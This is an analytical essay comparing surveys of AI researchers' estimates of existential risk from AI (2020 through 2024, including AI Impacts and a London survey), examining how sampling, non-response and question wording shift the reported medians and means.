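Clarke and colleagues mainly wanted to know how a catastrophe would happen. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused one and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. In three of the scenarios, people lose control to misaligned AI: a single system quickly takes over the world, many systems that have accidentally learned to seek influence turn against people, or systems gradually steer society towards goals that are easy to measure. The last two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse. The median was between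 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario. Clarke and colleagues calculated that it would have been about 28 points if respondents had split evenly into six groups, each certain of a different option. Few respondents were confident in their answers, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6.

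They also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. Individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author saw the unpublished paper. For a catastrophe within the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

A third version of the question asked respondents to imagine that people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or rationalism, the movements from which much of the field's staff and money came, did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median estimate rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. Bensinger instead asked people to compare our world with one that makes far more effort. Both sets of answers suggest that respondents thought the outcome depended a good deal on how much work people do, though some of the 2020 respondents were estimating the value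 of their own work.

### Why the broader question drew lower answers

The results of the two surveys are hard to reconcile. The 2020 question covered war, misuse and every other way AI could cause an existential catastrophe, while Bensinger's intent question covered only losses from AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended. A person who answered both consistently should have given at least as high a probability on the 2020 question. Yet the median answer was 10% on the 2020 question and 30% on Bensinger's.

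The mismatch is even larger if the scenarios are taken into account. The median respondent in 2020 gave the three scenarios with misaligned AI a combined 50% of the probability. Someone with a 10% chance of catastrophe who splits it that way has only 0.5 × 10% = 5% for misaligned AI, a sixth of Bensinger's median. (This is an illustration, since the median respondent on one question need not be the median respondent on the other.)

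The 2020 definition was broader than some respondents realised. It covered any catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader commented on the LessWrong version of the 2020 summary that this includes a nuclear war that aligned AI would have prevented if it had been built in time. The organisers confirmed that they had meant to include such cases but hadn't said so in the instructions, and one respondent remembered being unsure how to treat them. If everyone had counted them, the 2020 answers would presumably have been higher still.

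Both samples were small, so chance could explain the difference between the 2020 answers and those to Bensinger's research question, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference on his intent question. The median answer in 2020 was 10%, so at most 37 of the 75 respondents can have answered above 10%. In Bensinger's survey, 34 of 43 did so on the intent question and 27 of 43 on the research question. If both groups were random draws from the same population, a difference as large as the one on intent would occur only once or twice in a thousand attempts, and one as large as the difference on research about one time in six. These figures are rough because neither group was a random draw.

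The two surveys had different mixes of respondents. One of the organisers of the 2020 survey pointed to MIRI, which accounted for one of the 43 people who named an affiliation in 2020 and five of the 27 who did in 2021. This explains at most part of the difference in answers. Without the five declared MIRI respondents, the mean on Bensinger's intent question drops from 40% to 35%, and the median stays at 30%. Even if another 12 MIRI researchers were among the respondents who named no affiliation, and had given the 12 highest answers in that group, the median for everyone else would still be about 17%.

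The samples differed in other ways besides MIRI. The 2020 survey left out OpenAI and DeepMind and added eight organisations, several of which work mainly on governance or on a wider range of global risks. In Bensinger's survey, strategy researchers gave much lower answers than technical researchers, so a sample with more people like them would have a lower median. Their median of 16.5% on the intent question is not far from the 10% found in 2020. The 2020 organisers also looked for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, whereas Bensinger wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics. He guessed that his sample therefore had more alignment researchers who had seldom tried to forecast the risk. This fits the many comments from his respondents that their numbers were unreliable, though the 2020 respondents weren't confident either.

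Bensinger raised two possible biases in his own survey. Some respondents may have followed the argument that led to it and been drawn towards the numbers they saw there, an effect known as anchoring. Others knew that he worked at MIRI and considered the risk high, and may have wanted to please him or avoid looking complacent. Both would push answers up. There is no record of who had read the discussion, so nobody can measure either effect. A reader who kept a database of published risk estimates doubted that they could be large enough. This person had predicted a median of 6% on the research question before the results came out, and afterwards ranked the survey's figures about fourth highest of some 15 estimates. (Field leaders who answered a survey in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.)

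Social pressure could also have lowered some estimates in 2020. One respondent remembered feeling odd about answering 65% when respected colleagues would probably say 10%. This person gave the higher number anyway, but others may not have. Reluctance to sound alarmist *in public* is a weaker explanation for low estimates, because both surveys kept respondents' names private.

Bensinger's survey also let respondents write in a number, while the 2020 survey had them choose from a list that started at 0.0001% and had 14 options below 10% but only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes low answers look normal. Clarke explains in *Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) that the organisers used a list because people reason badly about very small probabilities when they have to write them down themselves. Having many small options helps someone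 who wants to answer 0.01%, but it may also have nudged respondents torn between 10% and 30% towards the lower figure. The data can't show whether it did, because everyone got the same list.

The wording of the outcome seems at least as important. The 2020 survey used the term "existential catastrophe", and the organisers suspected that some people took it to mean extinction despite the definition they supplied. Bensinger's "drastically less than it could have been" sounds milder, and he never said how much loss was drastic. He would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value, while others in the field reserve "existential catastrophe" for the loss of most of that value. A respondent who expects a comfortable future that falls far short of its potential could reasonably give Bensinger a high probability and the 2020 organisers a low one.

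Clarke later thought that the 2020 survey had asked precise questions about imprecise concepts. Respondents may then interpret the same question differently without anyone noticing, and the organisers average their answers as if they were comparable. He recommended more open questions and, because the field is small, perhaps interviews. Bensinger's optional comment box partly served this purpose. One respondent explained there that their 50% included worlds without advanced AI, and another that their 20% was a compromise between two definitions. There is no similar public record of what the 10% answers in 2020 meant.

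The mix of respondents and the wording of the outcome are the best supported of these explanations. Both predict a difference in the observed direction, and the replies contain some evidence for each. How much each contributed is unknown, because nobody gave the two wordings to randomly chosen halves of the same group.

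## The 2022 and 2023 surveys of machine-learning authors

AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning authors again in the summer of 2022, about a year after Bensinger's survey, and once more in October 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two widely signed open letters warned about the dangers of AI. Most of the questions stayed the same, so the answers should reflect any large shift in opinion.

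### Who answered

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts listed the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and set aside a random half for another group's survey. It wrote to about 4,271 of the others, and 738 (17%) answered at least some questions. After trying different payments, it offered $50 in the final round.

In 2023 AI Impacts added authors from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), it found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15% of the working addresses) answered at least one question. In a pilot, it offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money replied much more often, so AI Impacts offered everyone the $50. It also sent at least four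 reminders. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes.

Of the 2023 respondents, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and Grace and colleagues found that this group's views were very similar to those of the full sample. This suggests that adding four venues did little to change the mix of opinions.

### How respondents divided the 100%

AI Impacts asked everyone the five-outcome question in both years and got 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. The table also includes the 2016 means for comparison.

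| Long-run impact of HLMI | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 10% | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 20% | 25% | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% | 14% | 9% |

The median for the worst outcome was 5% in all three years, but the mean rose from 9% to 14% and then fell back to 9%. The share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

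The median can stay the same through all this because answers cluster on round numbers. Suppose 100 respondents from 2022 are ranked from the lowest answer to the highest. The first 25 say 0%, the next 27 give something between 0% and 10%, and the last 48 say 10% or more. The median falls between the 50th and 51st respondents, who both say 5%. If three of the respondents below 10% had said 10% instead, the median would have doubled.

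In 2023, about 42% of respondents gave a probability below 5%, 20% gave one between 5% and just under 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. The share giving 10% or more was about ten percentage points lower than in 2022. The median didn't change, though it is now well inside the group of answers around 5%.

The mean rose between 2016 and 2022 partly because more respondents gave very high answers. AI Impacts found that the share answering 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%. That 9% accounts for at least 4.5 points of the 14% mean (0.09 × 50).

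Grace and colleagues don't report the share of respondents who answered 50% or more in 2023, but their other figures put an upper limit on it. The 38% who answered 10% or more and the next 20%, who answered at least 5%, contribute at least 0.38 × 10 + 0.20 × 5 = 4.8 points to the mean of 9%, leaving 4.2 points. Anyone who answered 50% or more adds at least 40 points to the 10 already counted, so this group can be at most 4.2 ÷ 40, or about 11%, of respondents. The true share is probably well below that, and below the 2022 share of 9%, because the calculation assumes that nobody answered 15%, 20% or 30%.

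In 2022, 9% of respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was at least as likely as not, and in 2023, 58% gave it a chance of at least 5%. The claim that 5% of AI researchers expect extinction is therefore far off. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines are closer, but they make it sound as if researchers agree on a number, when a quarter of the 2022 respondents said 0% and nearly half said 10% or more.

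### Whether worry fell after 2022

The drop in risk estimates between 2022 and 2023 is surprising, because respondents came to expect powerful AI much sooner. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. If less time means less preparation, one might have expected the risk estimates to rise.

With samples this large, chance alone would very rarely produce a ten-point fall in the share of respondents answering 10% or more. But the surveys also differed in completion rate, with 73% of respondents finishing the questionnaire in 2022 and 95% in 2023. Of the 738 people who started in 2022, 179 have no answer to the five-outcome question.

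If those 179 people were less worried than the rest, the 2022 figures are too high. In the most extreme case, where all 179 would have answered below 10%, the share answering 10% or more would fall from 48% of 559 people to 36% of 738, slightly lower than in 2023. If all 179 had answered 0%, the mean would fall from 14% to about 10.6%.

People abandon long questionnaires for many reasons, so it is unlikely that everyone who left early was unworried. Drop-outs probably explain only part of the fall, if any. Still, 2022 was the only one of the three years in which many respondents didn't answer this question, and its mean was unusually high. The 14% is therefore weaker evidence than the 9% found in the surveys before and after it, and the three means are not good evidence that alarm rose and then subsided.

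The drop in the probability respondents gave to an extremely good outcome has lasted longer. The median fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023. The average probability given to an "on balance bad" outcome rose from 14% in 2016 to 18% in 2023.

### Optimists who take the worst outcome seriously

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Overall, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

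Someone can consistently think that things will probably go well and that there is an 8% chance of disaster. They might, for example, give 25% to "extremely good", 35% to "on balance good", 20% to "neutral", 12% to "on balance bad" and 8% to "extremely bad".

About 33% of all respondents were optimists who gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance (68% were optimists, and 48% of those gave it at least 5%). Since 58% of all respondents gave it at least 5%, more than half of the people at or above that level were optimists. Dividing researchers into optimists and "doomers" would put this third of the sample in both groups.

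### Do worried people answer more often?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 never replied. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was one of them. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspected that the survey attracted people with less email to answer and people "keen to have their voices heard", which would skew the sample toward junior researchers.

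Self-selection can greatly affect answers about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, with nearly the same extinction question as the 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the machine-learning authors. The wording, format and date also differed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend such an event are already interested in the danger.

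AI Impacts' respondents did not choose to come to an event about existential risk. Grace, replying to critics for AI Impacts, points out that most of them couldn't have known the survey would ask about it, because the invitation didn't mention risk. The invitation did link to earlier surveys and name some of the organisers, so a curious or well-informed person could have guessed. In 2022 she tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and some with no logos. Before reminders, 8–9% of people replied whichever logos they saw. She accepts that this wasn't a careful experiment, but if many people had responded because they supported MIRI, the response rates would probably have differed between invitations.

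Unworried people may also have opened the survey, seen what it was about and left. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined because he thought they were biased towards existential risk. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey (15%) left without answering anything. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share of people giving it 5% or more would drop from 58% to 49%, just enough to pull the median below 5%. That is very unlikely, because they could see only the first three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third page mentioned extinction.

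After that point, there was very little room for bias in 2023, because about 95% of respondents reached the end and 97% answered the five-outcome question. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if the people who left early or skipped a question were the least worried ones. This argument is much weaker for 2022, when more than a quarter of respondents didn't finish.

Grace's best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little" had at most discussed the subject a few times, so it seems unlikely that worry about extinction led them to take the survey. They gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Respondents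 who had thought about these impacts "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%.

A rough calculation with the five-outcome answers supports the same conclusion. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. Even if they included all of the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject, leaving that 10.3% out would still put 53% of the remaining respondents (47.5 ÷ 89.7) at 5% or more, so the median would still be at least 5%.

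One comparison in the journal paper needs more caution. The paper reports that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject gave the worst outcome a probability of more than 10%, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it. Those two groups would account for about 1,000 people. But only about 1,030 people in the whole sample gave that outcome 10% or more, so almost none of the roughly 970 others could have done so. At least one of these figures is probably wrong.

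### Seniority and other differences

Mitchell was right that senior authors replied less often. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Grace and colleagues conclude that this matters little, because seniority had little effect on the answers. The table shows how many people in each group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance in 2023.

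| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 58% |
| More than 1,000 citations | 59% |
| More than 10,000 citations | 56% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48% |

The conclusion holds up well for citations but is a little too strong for time in the field, because the share who gave 5% or more falls steadily with experience. That share was less than half among people with at least 20 years in their field, so their median was below 5%. The groups overlap, and the most experienced one may be small, but a sample with more veterans might have given a somewhat lower median.

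The team also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who hadn't replied. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but industry and academic researchers both gave the worst outcome a median probability of 5%. Women were 66% as common among respondents, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Since only about one person in ten in either group was a woman, their lower response rate can't have changed the overall figures much.

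People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those with degrees from Europe and North America. More replies from Asia might therefore have raised the risk estimates.

Mitchell objected that AI Impacts left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, because some researchers were never invited. The results describe authors at six technical venues and may not hold for people who study AI's effects on society.

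### What nobody knows about the other 85%

All these checks use either respondents' answers or public facts about non-respondents, so none of them measures what non-respondents think about risk.

A moderate difference of opinion between respondents and non-respondents would be enough to change the headline number. Among respondents, 58% gave the worst outcome a probability of 5% or more. For the median of everyone contacted to be at least 5%, about 49% of non-respondents would have to do the same (0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 49% is just over 50%). If the share among non-respondents were ten points lower than among respondents, the true median would be below 5%, perhaps closer to the 2% that Zhang and colleagues found in 2019.

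The broader finding is much harder to overturn. Fewer than a quarter of all authors would give at least 5% only if the share among non-respondents were below 20%, about a third of the share among respondents. The comparisons by seniority, sector and prior interest don't suggest a gap that large. It is therefore safe to say that at least a substantial minority of machine-learning authors take the risk seriously, though it is less certain that most do.

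In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Only 12 did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace takes these replies as a hint that opinions might account for about 10% of refusals, though she doubts the figure is that high. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring how the answers change. The 2023 pilot could offer a small version of this test, because the chance of payment brought in people who would otherwise not have responded.

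### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but took a long time to publish the results. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts has since published *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Other researchers have continued to use the 2023 answers for comparison. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the estimates of 241 language models with those of the 1,321 authors who had answered the same extinction question in 2023.

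## How wording changes the answers

In 2023 AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions about human extinction, chosen at random. Each question began "What probability do you put on", named a cause, and continued "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Any difference between the three sets of answers therefore comes from the wording or from chance.

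The table shows the wording that varied, with the medians and means from AI Impacts and the shares from Grace and colleagues. All participants received the five-outcome question in the last row.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General: "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
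| 100-year: "future AI advances", with "within the next 100 years" at the end | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Five-outcome: "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The last column must include answers of exactly 10%. The loss-of-control group's median is exactly 10%, and it would be higher if 51% of the group had answered above 10%.

### Why the loss-of-control answers are too high

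Loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route:

- Whenever people fail to control advanced AI and this causes extinction, AI advances have caused extinction.
- AI could also cause extinction without any loss of control. For example, a government might use an AI that obeys it perfectly to design a plague that kills everyone.
- A consistent person would therefore answer the general question with a probability at least as high as for loss of control. If everyone is consistent, the same is true of the medians and means of two similar groups.

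The answers went the other way. The loss-of-control group had a higher median, a higher mean and a larger share at 10% or more.

The 100-year question is also narrower than the general one, and it drew lower estimates, as it should. Adding a cause to the question raised the estimates instead.

The doubled median overstates the effect of mentioning loss of control. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was only four percentage points higher with that wording, but this moved the median from 5% to 10%, both popular round answers. The mean rose by about a fifth.

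The wording seems to have affected high answers more than low ones. According to Grace and colleagues, the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points for the general question and 29 for the question about loss of control. The bottom of each range must lie between zero and the median, which was 5% for the general question and 10% for loss of control. The top quarter of answers therefore began somewhere between 19% and 24% for the general question, and between 29% and 39% for loss of control.

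### Whether chance explains it

AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022, when it first asked both questions. The median was again 5% for the general question and 10% for the loss-of-control question, and the means were 15.7% and 20.5%. Grace, writing for AI Impacts that year, called the second median "weirdly" high and suggested that this might just be because different people had answered each question.

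Chance was a reasonable guess at the time, because only 149 people had answered the general question and 162 the other. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap in the means at least that large about one time in twelve. For the gap in 2023, when the groups were much larger, the figure is less than one in 100, and for the two years combined it is about one in 600. Chance is therefore no longer a good explanation, although the four-point difference in the share giving 10% or more in 2023 is less conclusive by itself.

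AI Impacts also mentioned the representativeness heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a picture they already have. Someone asked about "future AI advances" has to think of routes to extinction on their own and may not find one that seems believable. The loss-of-control question gives them one that is familiar from films and public debate.

One respondent's complaint fits this explanation. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". The loss-of-control question comes closest to specifying a mechanism, and it drew the highest answers.

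Respondents may also have understood the questions differently. Some may have read the loss-of-control question as asking how likely extinction is *if* people can't control advanced AI. Someone who sees a 40% chance of such a failure, and a 25% chance that it would then lead to extinction, should answer 10% (0.4 × 25%) but would answer 25% under this reading. Others may have thought that "AI advances causing" extinction excludes disasters that are the fault of careless people. The averages can't show how common either reading was.

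In the 2020 and 2021 surveys of safety researchers, the narrower question also drew the higher answers, and the means were 17 points apart. In this experiment, naming loss of control raised the mean among machine-learning authors by only three to five points. If safety researchers react similarly, naming a cause explains only a small part of the 17-point gap.

### The same people, a few minutes apart

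The gap between the extinction questions and the five-outcome question is larger. In 2023, respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9%. Nearly all of them also answered one of the extinction questions, where the mean across the three versions was about 16.6%.

The five-outcome answers should be higher, because "extremely bad" can include disasters short of extinction and the question tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. A respondent could give a lower answer without contradicting herself if she thought that permanently losing power might not be so bad, for instance because wise machines would look after everyone. That view is unusual, though, and probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

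The answer format is a more likely cause. A respondent with no idea might give each of the five outcomes 20%, but might write 50% when asked for a single probability. If one respondent in ten did this, the mean would be three percentage points higher on the extinction question (0.1 × 30). The five-outcome format also makes people think about good outcomes and assign them some probability.

The medians are much closer than the means, and Grace and colleagues suggest that most respondents who gave some probability to "extremely bad" were thinking of extinction or something similar. Grace is more cautious in her later FAQ for AI Impacts, where she writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents mentioned other dangers in written comments.

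Answers to the extinction questions also cast doubt on the apparent fall in worry after 2022. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, but the means for the general extinction question (15.7% and 16.2%) and the loss-of-control question (20.5% and 19.4%) barely changed. The 2022 groups were small, but a real five-point drop would probably have been visible in the two questions together.

### Larger effects on forecast dates

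Wording makes a much bigger difference to forecasts of when AI will match people. AI Impacts asks some respondents when HLMI, which it defines by *tasks*, will be possible. It asks others about full automation of labour, which it defines as machines being able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

Respondents in the HLMI group are also randomly assigned one of two answer formats. Half are given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each. The other half are given three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimate a probability for each. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. The table shows how many years after the survey the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance.

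| Question and format | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, both formats combined | 37 years | 24 years |
| Every task, respondents write down years | 29 years | 17 years |
| Every task, respondents write down probabilities | 46 years | 34 years |
| Every occupation, both formats combined | 142 years | 93 years |

In 2023 the forecast for occupations was 2116, about 70 years later than the forecast of 2047 for tasks. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. As with the extinction questions, the answers seem inconsistent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

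Grace and colleagues don't know why the two sets of questions get different answers, but the questions differ in several ways. Before the question on all occupations, respondents forecast when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and then name a job that they think will be among the last to go. The most common kind of job they named was in computing and mathematics, close to their own. Thinking about hard cases may have made their forecasts later. The task question also includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation question doesn't. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some people may be thinking of when employers will actually use the machines, despite the instruction to ignore this.

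A third method gives a date close to the task forecast. AI Impacts asked respondents how far their research area had progressed towards human-level performance since they entered it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, which makes the 93-year forecast for occupations look like an outlier.

The gap between the answers of people asked for years and those asked for probabilities is harder to explain by differences in meaning, because both groups read the same definition of HLMI. One possible reason is that people who are unsure give middling probabilities for whatever periods the form offers. Someone who writes 10%, 30% and 60% for 10, 20 and 40 years doesn't reach 50% until after year 30, but might have written "20 years" if asked directly when the chance would reach 50%. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the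 two equal weight. The widely quoted date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

Even so, the forecasts shortened by 12 years between 2022 and 2023 in both formats. If the wording stays the same, a change over time can be real even when the forecasts themselves depend on the wording. This supports comparing AI Impacts surveys with one another, but not with surveys that used different questions.

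### Rare events and very small numbers

AI Impacts asked all three extinction questions as percentages, so its experiment can't show how a different answer format would change the results. Karger, Tetlock and colleagues compared two formats in a survey of college graduates that they ran alongside their forecasting tournament. People who answered in percentages gave a median existential risk of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

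The second group had both new examples and a new answer format, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about which mattered more. One pointed to the format, because people mostly see odds such as "one in a million" used for very unlikely events and percentages for events that might well happen. Another thought the examples mattered more, and proposed a test in which one group sees rare events as percentages and another sees common events, such as a coin landing tails, as odds.

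If AI researchers reacted like the college graduates, their 5% would mean almost nothing. In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they would:

- People who really believe the chance is one in a million, but feel they should write a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why they would write 5%.
- Many researchers answered 10%, 50% or more. It would be strange if all these people also meant tiny numbers, or if they meant what they wrote and only those who wrote 5% did not.
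- People who have thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI have probably come across other rare dangers along the way. If such examples lowered estimates, this group should give lower answers than other respondents, but it gave higher ones.
- As far as Grace knows, only one study has found the effect. Even if others find it too, the lower answers may not be the more reliable ones.

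The journal paper by Grace and colleagues adds that researchers' technical training may make them less susceptible.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because college graduates whose answers could fall as low as 1 in 15 million gave a median of 5% when asked for a percentage. They may have had no number in mind until they saw the range on the form, rather than a tiny number that they rounded up. The third reason is better, but people may think a lot about AI risk because it worries them, which could hide any tendency of that thinking to lower their estimates.

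The last reason matters most because the lightning example may lower answers just as a percentage box raises them, in which case neither figure is the graduates' real estimate. The tournament's 88 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, which is far below 5% but also far above 1 in 15 million.

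A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's experts, most of whom already had considered views. A reader reasonably replied that an effect smaller than a nearly millionfold one could still be large. Also, most machine-learning authors have thought much less about extinction than the tournament's experts. The 2023 survey had no version that asked for odds, although it would be easy to give one to a random group of respondents.

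### Asking for the greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London did not ask for probabilities. In June and July 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI to a large preprint archive since 2020. The group included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The researchers offered no payment. They analysed 4,260 responses and published the results in March 2026.

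One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each reply. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). About 126 replies (3.4%) were about existential risk.

The 3.4% depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted replies about alignment and control (4.0%), the development of very advanced AI (2.0%), general safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One reply in the disempowerment category was about humans eventually losing power as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what AI Impacts asks about in its extinction questions. Adding these four categories to the 3.4% gives 12%, if no reply falls into two of them. The share of people whose top worry was a disaster of the kind AI Impacts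 describes is therefore between 3.4% and 12%, and probably nearer the lower end, since many replies about alignment or safety may concern smaller problems.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the replies, answers that the survey "suggests not". Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about alignment or control. But even the full 12% would not support the claim in the title.

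Asking researchers for their greatest worry doesn't measure how serious they think other risks are. A researcher who answers "misinformation" because she sees it every day may still give extinction a 5% chance. She would belong both to the 97% in the London survey and to the half of the 2023 respondents who gave extinction 5% or more. In principle, all of the 97% could be like her. Similarly, a median estimate of 5% doesn't show that researchers spend much time worrying about extinction.

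AI Impacts' own data support this reading. In 2023 it asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and large-scale manipulation of public opinion came second with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals was not among the top five. The two surveys found broadly similar top concerns among researchers, even though AI Impacts also found a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction. Asking the same people both questions could show how many of those who write "misinformation" also see a serious risk of extinction.

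### What each team says about the other

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of the AI Impacts survey undermines its findings, because AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special access to the future and left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Their point about special access is good, but their claim about other kinds of risk is too strong, because the survey's 11 scenarios included bias, inequality and authoritarian control, and respondents could add their own.

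In the FAQ, Grace criticizes an earlier publication of the London survey's results. She objects that the response rate was only 4%, that the team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, that the way it chose the population wasn't transparent, and that it excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. The 2026 paper explains how the team found the authors it surveyed and says that it kept only completed questionnaires from people who had ticked a consent box. The team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to respond, but doesn't measure how much this affected the results.

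O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, almost twice Grace's figure. Both figures are correct, but O'Donovan's counts everyone who *started* the survey, while Grace's counts only people whose answers the team analysed. The table applies the same definitions to both surveys and gives each rate as a share of all the addresses the team wrote to.

| Who counts as a respondent | London survey (2024) | AI Impacts (2023) |
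|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened or started the survey | 7.6% | 16.3% |
| Everyone who finished it | 5.3% | 13.2% |
| Everyone in the analysis | 4.3% | 13.8% |

AI Impacts' usual figure of 15% is slightly higher because it leaves out addresses that didn't work. Its response rate is more than twice the London survey's on every definition, probably in large part because it paid people $50. Grace is right that her survey had a higher response rate, but comparing her 15% with the London team's 4% somewhat exaggerates the difference.

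### Whether the questions are leading

Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president, told Scientific American that many of AI Impacts' questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His main example was that respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that with such an assumption, almost any result could support alarming conclusions.

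In the London survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither, although the survey didn't define the term. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as a concern (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't).

However, the assumption doesn't seem to have raised the risk estimates. It appears in the five-outcome question, which had the lowest mean of the four. The general extinction question doesn't include it, and its mean was seven points higher.

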